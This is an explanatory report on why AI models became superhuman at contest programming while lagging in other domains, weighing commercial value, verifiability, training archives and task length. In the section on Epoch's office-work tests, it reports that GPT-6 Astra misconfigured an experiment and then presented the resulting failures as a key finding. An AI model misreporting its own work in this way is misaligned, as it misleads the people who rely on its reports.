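Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. In February 2026, the company announced that the agent's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $2.5 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's total run-rate revenue was then $14 billion (Axios, *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, 2026), so Claude Code made up about 18 percent of it.

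Both figures have since grown several times over. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts Claude Code at more than $14 billion by June 2026 and the whole company at about $65 billion by the end of July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the latest company total, $81 billion. Claude Code's share seems to have stayed at around a fifth, but coding's total share must be higher, because many programmers use Anthropic's models through other companies' tools.

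Coding agents also use far more computing than a chat does, and Anthropic earns about 80 percent of its revenue from usage-based charges. Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus. In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 percent of those who did spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500.

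This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses the heaviest coding users but average users of everything else. It does show how much some customers will pay. At $1,500 a month, an agent costs $18,000 a year, or 13.5 percent of a median developer's pay, so it pays for itself if it saves the developer about one working hour in seven.

OpenAI's coding revenue is harder to isolate. The company's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026 after demand rose sharply for its agents, including the coding agent Codex, according to La República's *Ingresos anualizados de OpenAI superan los US$40.000 millones antes de OPI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes later growth to newer models and business products. Neither source gives a figure for coding revenue. Huxiu reports that Codex reached 20 million weekly users in August,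 though that count may include people who use OpenAI's agents for office work.

### Whether the money goes into training for code

At a run-rate of $14 billion, a 1 percent increase in Claude Code's sales is worth $140 million a year. Anthropic could spend tens of millions of dollars on training environments that made the agent slightly better and soon recover the money. If a crossword product earned $10 million a year, a 1 percent increase would bring in only $100,000 a year, perhaps less than one engineer's salary. A company that compares expected returns will build far more environments for code than for crosswords, even if crosswords are just as easy to check.

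AI companies keep most of their actual spending on environments secret. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on environments of every kind, not only coding ones. TechCrunch reported the same month that Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for AI companies, was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000, nearly four times the median developer's pay. This suggests that its customers highly valued good environments.

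Figures for computing power don't show how much goes to training on code either. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has made $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and lease agreements, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. The total doesn't separate training from serving customers, or training on code from other training.

OpenAI visibly trained at least one model, GPT-5-Codex, for paid coding. It is a September 2025 version of GPT-5 fine-tuned for software engineering. Louie's *Why Are So Many of the AI Success Stories AI for Coding?* reports that GPT-5 succeeded on 33.9 percent of the tasks in OpenAI's own test of refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, while GPT-5-Codex succeeded on 51.3 percent. The training evidently improved performance on the commercial task it targeted, as the third step requires.

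The best evidence on how AI companies assign staff is a remark by Andrej Karpathy, the OpenAI co-founder who proposed in 2025 that AI most easily automates tasks it can practise. In a post that Willison quoted in April 2026, Karpathy gave two reasons for the dramatic progress in coding. The work can be checked automatically, and it is worth more to business customers, so "the biggest fraction of the team" works on improving it. Karpathy knows the industry well, but he had left OpenAI to found an education company, and he gave no staffing numbers.

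Coding products may also have sold well because AI was already good at code. Louie puts Claude Code's revenue run-rate at just over $500 million around the time OpenAI's system solved all twelve ICPC problems. Revenue earned in 2026 cannot have paid for the training behind that result. Companies may have invested earlier because they expected such revenue, but those expectations probably depended partly on how well the models could already program.

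Louie offers a different explanation for the sales. The people who build AI coding tools are programmers who use them all day, so they notice at once when a new version is worse. A team building a tool for hospital managers has to find hospital managers and ask them. This advantage doesn't depend on automatic tests and would exist even if coding tools earned very little.

### Karpathy's refinement

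Karpathy developed the point further in a talk at AI Ascent, an event for founders and researchers held on 20 April (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). He was trying to explain why AI ability is so uneven. The same model could reorganize 100,000 lines of code and then advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though they were going there to wash their car.

Ease of checking doesn't explain the failure on the car wash question, which has a short right answer that a computer could mark instantly. In the transcript *Andrej Karpathy* (Sequoia Capital, 2026), Karpathy suggests that ability depends on a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He said that companies create more training environments for economically valuable work such as code, and that they probably left out many checkable tasks because skill at them would not be useful enough.

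Karpathy gave chess as an example of a company's choice. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, and many people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy said he thought the real reason was that someone at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining set. He described this as public information that he had seen on the internet.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, reports that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those by players rated 1,800 or higher. This shows that somebody selected the games with some care. The paper does not compare GPT-4 with a copy trained without the games, so the size of their effect remains unknown.

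The example fits the explanation that "labs care" better than one based on revenue, because OpenAI had little to gain commercially from a chatbot that plays chess. It also concerns pretraining, in which the model imitates recorded moves and no program checks whether it wins. If Karpathy is right, the example shows that a developer's choice of data can produce a jump in one skill, whatever the reason for the choice.

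Ten days after the talk, Karpathy (2026) made the stronger claim on X that revenue and market size determine what the leading companies put into their reinforcement learning data. He added that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with this explanation.

A tidier version is in circulation. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, published a summary of the talk on his blog that includes this formula:

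capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

According to the page, an AI wrote the summary. Karpathy read it and found no glaring mistakes, but he gave no formula in the talk. The formula changes the argument. If the factors multiplied, a task with no economic value could never show a spike in ability, yet chess did. The formula also counts economic value twice, once directly and once through the training attention it attracts. In the talk, value matters because it influences what companies train on, so two tasks that received the same training should improve equally, even if one were worth a thousand times more.

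### Contests have almost no customers

If companies train mainly for revenue, it is puzzling that AI surpassed the best humans at contest programming before it could do a professional programmer's whole job. Businesses don't buy solutions to AtCoder problems, and OpenAI has even paid to sponsor contests.

One explanation is that contest skill is a by-product of training for paid coding work. OpenAI said it had not trained a model or built a harness specifically for the 2025 ICPC, which seems to support this explanation. GPT-5, which was already on sale, solved eleven of the twelve problems. OpenAI also used general-purpose models at the IOI that year, and the developer of the system that won in Tokyo said it was comparable to a model about to go on sale.

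But a model that had no special training for one event may still have been trained on thousands of problems from earlier events. Ordinary commercial models are trained on such problems. NVIDIA's general-purpose Nemotron 3 Nano, for example, was trained with reinforcement learning on 22,000 contest tasks. OpenAI's statement rules out a model made for the ICPC, but contest problems could still make up a large share of the training of all its models.

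The order of events also counts against the by-product explanation. If contest skill were a side effect of skill at paid coding work, one would expect skill at paid work to come first. But OpenAI's o3 was strong at contests before further training on everyday development work turned it into Codex. Similarly, in September 2025 GPT-5 could solve eleven problems that tested the world's best student teams, but it failed two thirds of OpenAI's refactoring tasks until the company trained it further. This isn't proof, because contest and refactoring scores are not on the same scale.

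Influence in the opposite direction is more plausible. Contest problems come with precise statements and sometimes with good tests, so a company that wants a model to reason well about code can train on them with little preparation. A real software project takes more, because someone has to install it, choose a task and write tests. A company interested only in paying customers might therefore begin with contest problems and add realistic work later.

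Another explanation is that AI companies used contests to measure progress. A contest provides new problems, automatic marking and a ranking of humans for comparison, at little cost. This explains the early effort better than revenue does, since DeepMind built AlphaCode in 2022, three years before Claude Code went on sale. OpenAI later used simulated Codeforces contests to show how much better its first reasoning models were than GPT-4o.

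A published score can also influence what a company trains its models to do. Once customers and journalists compare models by their Codeforces ratings, a developer has a reason to add training that raises the rating, even if no customer needs the skill. Outsiders can seldom tell how much this has affected training, because companies that publish their scores usually keep the mix of training tasks secret.

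Publicity accounts for some of the rest. A win over famous humans gets far more press coverage than a higher benchmark score, and OpenAI could choose when to compete. This helps explain why a company would sponsor an event, send engineers to Tokyo and perhaps spend heavily on computing power for a single afternoon. Publicity is a poor explanation of the underlying ability, because wanting headlines does not enable a model to solve contest problems. OpenAI presumably wanted headlines in 2025 too, when it stayed out of the algorithm division.

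Teams with less powerful general models have had more reason to build systems specifically for contests. The GrandCode team, NVIDIA and Sakana AI all built such systems on top of existing models. All three could expect attention from the results, and NVIDIA's method also uses large numbers of the company's own chips.

These systems show that building specifically for contests works, but they depended on general models that other teams, or other parts of the same company, had already trained. GrandCode's starting model could already solve most of the test problems before the team modified it. OpenAI built o1-ioi specifically for contests in 2024, then dropped that approach when o3 did better without a hand-built strategy. Special preparation for contests seems most useful to a team whose general model isn't yet good enough.

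Companies probably began working on contests because they needed a way to measure their models, and the desire for publicity shaped much of how they staged the matches. The models' ability most likely came from general training on checkable problems, including many contest problems. Revenue from coding helped pay to expand that training, especially in 2026, but it does not explain why models became so good at problems that no customer pays to have solved.

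### Separating value from ease of checking

Software development as a whole has both money and automatic checks, so it can't show which mattered more. A better comparison would hold one roughly constant and vary the other. The table sorts some tasks by how much customers pay and how easily a computer can check the result.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Making a program run faster | Preventing rare errors when a program does several things at once, legal advice |
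| Little or no market | Contest problems, programs in esoteric languages | Poetry |

The two software tasks in the top row make the most useful comparison because the same customers pay for both and the same companies train for both. Marc Brooker has observed that agents are better at speeding up programs than at avoiding these rare errors, which suggests that checks explain the difference. But this is one engineer's judgement, and avoiding the errors is also harder for humans.

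Legal advice is a rougher comparison. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American lawyer earns more than the median software developer, and American lawyers together earn well over $100 billion a year. High pay alone should have led AI companies to train heavily for legal work. If AI still improved more slowly in law than in coding, the difficulty of checking legal advice would be a natural explanation, but so would confidential documents, professional rules and the shortage of lawyers on AI companies' staff.

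The tasks in the bottom left of the table suggest the opposite. Contest problems and Brainfuck programs are both easy to check, and neither has many customers. AI beats the best humans at contests, but the models tested in *EsoLang-Bench* failed nearly all the Brainfuck problems. Companies have trained extensively on contest problems and probably very little on Brainfuck. Karpathy's "labs care" explanation would predict this, if labs can care about a task for reasons other than revenue. But Brainfuck is also deliberately hard to use and has few examples to learn from, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to labs neglecting it.

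An experiment could separate these causes more cleanly. Researchers would start from one model and choose several tasks that are equally easy to check and initially equally hard for it, but differ greatly in market size. They would give each task the same number of environments and the same computing power. If the model improved at the same rate on every task, commercial value would matter only through how much companies spend. Researchers could then keep spending fixed and make the checks less accurate, to measure how much accurate checking contributes.

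Karpathy told founders at Sequoia Capital's event that if they work in a checkable domain that the big companies have neglected, they can build environments and train a model themselves. Nous Research trained a model on contest problems in much this way over four days, without a large budget or any obvious customers. But the run started from a reasoning model that another company had paid to develop, so it still benefited from earlier commercial spending.

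Money can also make a task easier to check. A company that sees a market for legal AI can pay lawyers to write detailed marking schemes and then use another model to apply them. Karpathy said in the same talk that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and suggested using a council of AI judges for writing. If legal AI then improved quickly, both theories could explain it, because commercial demand would have funded the checks that made the training possible.

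Anthropic's move into office work may provide better evidence. In January 2026 it released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates applications for people who don't write code. Citing the prospectus, Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. Anthropic therefore has a growing commercial reason to train for office tasks of all kinds. If money matters most, Cowork should improve about as fast at advising on a business plan as at reconciling two sets of accounts. If being able to check the work matters more, Cowork should improve much faster at reconciling accounts, because a program can confirm that the totals agree.

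## Whether the explanation fits other domains

Contest programming has automatic checks, fast feedback and a large archive of solved problems, so its results alone cannot show which of these proposed causes matters most. Other domains have only some of them. If one cause explains most of AI's progress, AI should do well wherever that cause is present, even without the others.

### Board games

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. IBM and Google gained publicity, but the market for strong chess and Go programs is tiny, so AI evidently doesn't need paying customers to surpass the best humans.

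Chess and Go are both extremely easy to check. The rules determine who has won, a computer can apply them almost instantly, and a program can play itself as often as it likes. But easy checking helps only once someone finds a method that can learn from it. Go was just as easy to check in 1997 as in 2016. Deep Blue played chess by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that experts had tuned. That approach failed in Go because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good scoring formula. DeepMind succeeded by training neural networks to judge positions.

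Go also provides a clean test of how much the archive of human games matters. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. They also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day.

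AlphaGo Zero didn't need an archive because even random play ends with a winner, so a beginner's games contain some information about which moves help. A contest model does need an archive to reach its first occasional successes, because random characters will never pass the tests for the shop problem.

A more recent case is the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best models took six months to go from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty. Strong human players test themselves at higher difficulties, so this is not a superhuman result, but it is fast progress at a task with a clear outcome and almost no market.

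### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language, wrote ordinary proofs and scored 35 points within the human time limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that the olympiad officially certified this gold-medal result. An OpenAI model also reached gold-medal level in 2025.

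In mathematics, the formal approach lost its lead even though a computer can check a formal proof exactly and an ordinary proof needs a judge, so ease of checking can't have been the only factor. One likely reason is that people have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in any formal language, which gave models more to learn from. Developers also found ways to grade ordinary proofs well enough for training.

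Chojecki (2025), in *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks*, describes what a grader's inconsistency does to the training signal. If *Q* is the mark that a proof receives, its variance has two parts:

Var(*Q*) = E[Var(*Q* | proof)] + Var(E[*Q* | proof])

The left-hand part is noise, the variation in marks when a grader marks the same proof repeatedly. The other part reflects real differences between proofs. Suppose half of a model's proofs are right, and a grader passes a right proof 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 10 percent of the time. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise. Averaging nine independent gradings cuts the noise to 0.01, but averaging doesn't help if the grader overlooks the same gap every time. A proof checker has no noise because it always gives the same proof the same verdict.

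Marking only the final answer can reward flawed reasoning, so developers need graders that judge the whole proof. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tested a language model that graded proofs using a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. Its marks differed from experts' marks by less than one point on average, on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. When it picked the best of 16 proofs, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only judged proofs right or wrong. Human experts' choices would have averaged 4.62.

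In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs. Experts scored proofs as 0, ½ or 1, and the model learned to match their scores and list the faults in each proof. Because it could give the right score while inventing faults, the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real. They then trained a proof-writing model, rewarding it for high scores and for assessing its own proofs accurately. As its proofs became harder to grade, the researchers ran the grader many times on each one and used the results as new training data in place of expert scores. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, with proofs written in ordinary language.

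These methods are least reliable on open problems, which have no reference solution or marking scheme. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a formal language. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

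The two cases suggest that a proof checker matters most when nobody already knows the answer. An olympiad marker can compare a proof with a known solution, while Lean can check a proof that no human has understood. The certificate doesn't show whether Claude found the main ideas in Lean or in ordinary language, so the checker may have done more to confirm the proof than to produce it. A checker also can't verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, though people can read the statement, which is much shorter than its proof.

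The same month, Anthropic's new model built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, as Linford reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026). The archive did help in that case, because mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s.

If AI helps most where people can check its work, mathematicians' output should have risen faster than other researchers'. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared mathematics listings on the preprint server arXiv with a weighted mix of other fields that had tracked mathematics closely until the end of 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, mathematics listings were 11.9 percent above the level this mix predicted. Listings rose 20.3 percent in high-energy theory but only 2.6 percent in experimental nuclear physics, where checking an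 idea requires apparatus.

One exception to the pattern is electrical engineering and systems, where listings fell by 8.6 percent even though engineers can test much of that work by simulation. A count of papers also doesn't show how many are correct or worth reading.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had overtaken humans at persuasion. Humans might have been expected to keep their lead there, because no computer can test whether an argument would convince a stranger. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift relative to people who chatted about something neutral.

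| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual persuader beat the AI's average. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers, though the canvassers had to type.

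Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, but the measurement is slow and noisy. The median conversation took 14 minutes, whereas an online judge can compare two programs in seconds. If shifts in opinion typically varied by 20 points from person to person, a developer would need around 6,300 conversations in each of two styles to reliably detect a one-point difference between them.

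A developer can reduce the human time needed by training a model to predict people's reactions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used 56,283 conversations on 707 political issues to train a model that predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. At 14 minutes each, the training conversations would have taken about 13,000 hours. After that, the predictor could score new replies without any people, much as a contest system tests its own programs before submitting them. Persuasion can therefore be measured well enough to train on, but doing so takes much more human time than in contest programming.

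The AI systems that beat the debaters do not seem to have needed such training. They were commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by providing information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI won by supplying more information, which it could do because it was trained on a great deal of text and writes quickly.

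Persuasion is therefore an exception to any claim that AI surpasses humans only where a computer can check the work. General training gave the models enough knowledge and fluency to surpass humans at it. Training on people's ratings of answers may also have helped, since highly rated answers are often convincing.

### Housework and translation

Household robots have the opposite combination of features. Anyone can see whether a robot has loaded the dishwasher, and a robot that did it reliably would sell in enormous numbers. Yet Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. Slow practice and scarce data have held them back. A robot practises in real time and may break the plates, and the web has no archive of hand movements comparable to its text.

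*LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives translation as an example of a task that is almost as hard to check as to do, because one would have to translate the passage again to be sure. AI nevertheless translates routine text well, mostly because people have published vast numbers of translations for it to learn from. AI can evidently become good at translation through imitation alone, but it is harder to say whether it is better than the best human translators, since good judges disagree about style.

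### Professional work

Much office work is valuable and leaves plenty of documents for AI to imitate, but a computer can check only parts of it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. In the October round, people graded the results from six models against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task, and the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

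The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of their runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The experiment's code may have worked as written, so an automatic test might well have passed it.

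Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

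This is good evidence that AI can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at ordinary work, but it comes from one small organisation with unusual tasks. Epoch also drops tasks that AI has mastered, such as a basic chart-making task, removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. This keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

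AI also comes fairly close to professionals on other tests. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5 percent on multi-hour tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

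AI may surpass professionals first on the parts of their work that have an answer key. In a 2025 Microsoft study that Margondai and colleagues discuss, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80 percent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. But the cases were unusually difficult, and the physicians could not search for information or consult colleagues as they normally would. The task also left out parts of medicine that have no answer key, namely examining a patient and following the treatment for months.

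### The domains side by side

| Domain | Checkable | Fast loop | Archive | Commercial value | AI's standing, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Yes | Yes | Large, with solutions | Very low | Ahead of the best humans |
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Large but unnecessary | Very low | Far ahead of the best humans |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mostly, with a marking scheme | Yes | Large, with solutions | Very low | Gold-medal level since 2025 |
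| Open problems in mathematics | Yes, with formal proofs | Yes | Large, but without the answers | Low | Has solved some that humans could not |
| Persuasion by text | Yes, but noisily | No | Many arguments, few records of their effects | Considerable | Ahead of debate champions |
| Translation | Poorly | No | Very large | High | Strong on routine text |
| Small software fixes | Yes | Yes | Very large | Very high | Solves nearly all benchmark tasks |
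| Maintaining large software | Partly | Partly | Very large | Very high | Uneven, and weaker on long tasks |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | By human graders | No | Moderate | High | Below the standard for employees |
| Housework | Yes | No | Small | Very high | Far behind most adults |

Commercial value is the worst guide to how AI compares with humans. AI is ahead in several domains with almost no customers and far behind in housework, where there would be many. Ease of checking is a better guide, but it would lead us to expect success at housework and failure at persuasion, which is wrong on both counts. Apart from persuasion, all of AI's clear victories over humans are in domains that have both easy checking and a fast feedback loop. The archive of human work explains why AI can be good at translation without good checks, and how a language model can begin to practise.

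These ratings are rough, and anyone who knows how well AI performs in each domain could be tempted to adjust them to fit the explanation. Ten domains are far too few to estimate the effect of each cause separately.

### Short and self-contained problems

Contest problems are also short and self-contained, which the table leaves out. The shop problem fits in a paragraph that contains everything needed to solve it. A programmer who changes a ten-year-old payroll system may have to read thousands of files, learn why a former colleague wrote a strange exception, and ask the accounts department whether it still matters. AI's success at contests might have more to do with the problems being short and self-contained than with their being checkable.

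Persuasion supports this idea, because the typical conversation was short and needed no private information. A 2024 comparison on automatically scored research-engineering tasks is a more direct test. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when given two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when given 32. Extra time helped people more, even though the work was equally checkable at both time limits. The crossover point has probably moved since then, because today's models can work for much longer.

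Software benchmarks show a similar gap. In both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a model changes real software projects and tests check the result, but Pro has longer and harder tasks. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists best scores of 97.0 percent on Verified and 59.1 percent on Pro. The difference between these scores exaggerates the effect of length, because they come from different models, and companies using their own harnesses have reached about 80 percent on Pro. Memorization may also have raised scores on Verified. In research that Margondai and colleagues cite, models could often name the faulty file from the bug report alone, and did so far more often for projects in the benchmark than for others.

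Passing such tests is only part of maintaining software, because a change can pass every test and still make later changes harder. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of the research on AI coding, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) propose that AI brings real gains on new code, but that these gains shrink or reverse on mature projects. No study in the review was designed to test this proposal, but it fits the finding by He and colleagues that AI raised output much more in recent projects than in older ones.

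Skill at contests and mathematics also does not guarantee skill at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on the software index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on tasks from 11 fields but calls it bad at software engineering. Mathematics and software benchmarks both rely heavily on automatic checks, so checkability can't explain why one company's model leads on mathematics and another's on software. What the companies train for probably explains part of the difference.

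AI can succeed at very long tasks, as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Its success probably depends on whether it can check its work along the way. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Without intermediate checks, the model will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. If a checker immediately rejects each faulty step and the model retries it, the model will finish after about 1,010 step attempts. Lean provides this kind of check for every step of a proof. A software project's tests catch some mistakes early, but they can't detect that today's design will cause trouble next year.

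A task can also be short, self-contained and checkable but still hard for AI. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles with exact answers, and people take a median of 2.2 minutes to solve one. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored under 5 percent. Each puzzle depends on an unfamiliar rule, so the archive of past problems was little help to models. Scores have risen greatly since then. The early failure mainly shows that models still depended on having seen similar problems.

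### A census of self-improvement loops

Tan and colleagues tried to measure how strongly AI improvement depends on checks. They collected 45 systems, published between 2022 and August 2026, that improve themselves. To qualify, a system had to read the record of its own attempts, use it to change its own data, harness or adjustable numbers, start the next round from the changed version, and report a number on a named benchmark. Some systems did this in more than one domain, so the researchers counted 55 loops in total.

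The researchers sorted 22 domains by what it takes to check practical work in each. Their results add up to the following totals for each level.

| How people check the work | Domains | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests or matching an exact answer | 9 | 41 |
| Simulation | 2 | 10 |
| Reproducing a published result | 2 | 2 |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | 3 | 1 |
| Expert judgement | 6 | 1 |

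Domains that are harder to check tend to have fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This could be because AI is already better at the checkable domains, which would make them easier places to start. To test this, the researchers held AI's existing ability constant for the 17 domains with a suitable score, and the correlation with difficulty of checking was still −0.67. When they instead held difficulty of checking constant, the correlation between ability and the number of loops fell to 0.45, which could be due to chance.

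This comparison is too crude to support precise correlations. The software score comes from Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, while the scores for history, philosophy, health and economics come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answering multiple-choice questions. Current models would surely score higher in those four subjects, and since none of those subjects has a loop, the higher scores would probably make ability look even less important.

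The requirement to report a benchmark number is a more serious problem, because it favours domains that already have benchmarks. A law firm whose system improved from partners' comments would not qualify unless the firm published a score. Researchers who build such systems are usually programmers, and may choose code because they know it well and can test it easily. The census therefore shows only where researchers have built and measured loops, and loops may work in other domains too.

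Its two ways of counting also give different results. Tan and colleagues say that 69 percent of the 45 systems improve against a target that a machine can check, but this excludes ten that use scores from games or simulators. Those scores are automatic too, and including those systems raises the share to 91 percent, or 41 of 45.

Having a loop is different from surpassing humans. The census omits chess and Go, lists no loop for persuasion, and lists only one for research-level mathematics. As of August 2026, the researchers put AI's success on one collection of open mathematical problems at about zero, but three months later Claude and Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

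### What nobody has measured

To show that AI is superhuman at a task, someone has to score people and AI on the same scale. Contests do this routinely. Nobody ranks the world's best head teachers or marriage counsellors, so an AI that surpassed them might go unnoticed.

Uneven measurement could produce the whole pattern even if there were no real difference between domains. Suppose there are 100 checkable tasks and 100 others, and AI is ahead of humans at 20 of each. If researchers measure 80 percent of the checkable tasks but only 10 percent of the rest, they will find AI ahead at about 16 checkable tasks and two others. AI would seem to do eight times as well at checkable tasks. A fair comparison would use the share of measured tasks at which AI is ahead, which is 20 percent in both groups.

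Actual benchmark coverage is about that uneven. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, matches 29 benchmarks to the tasks in 923 American occupations. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The map leaves out benchmarks that AI has already mastered and those that don't require a model to act as an agent, so it misses many medical question sets. Mercor also sells benchmarking services and gains from showing that more benchmarks are needed. Even so, these choices alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

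Persuasion supports the objection. Comparing AI with elite debaters required more than 1,000 conversations for the debaters alone, and AI may have been ahead for some time before anybody ran the experiment. Epoch's test is evidence against the objection, because its staff graded hard-to-check work by hand and found that AI was not good enough. Selection therefore probably exaggerates the link between how easily work can be checked and how well AI does it, but it can't account for all of the link. A better estimate would require measuring AI's performance on a random sample of human work, including tasks that are hard to judge.

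### Training on written criteria

Developers don't have to accept that a task is hard to check. They can pay experts to write grading criteria for it and have a language model apply them. Suppose a model must advise a tenant whose landlord has kept a deposit. A lawyer might give 5 points for stating the correct deadline for a claim, 3 for listing the evidence the tenant needs, and 2 for explaining it all in plain language. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *cᵢ* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

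*R* = Σ*wᵢcᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

An answer that states the deadline plainly but omits the evidence scores 0.7. The model can write 16 answers and learn from the differences between their scores, as it would with test results.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with their best method scored about 30 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a grader that gave each answer a single overall mark. Breaking a judgement into small questions evidently made the grader more useful.

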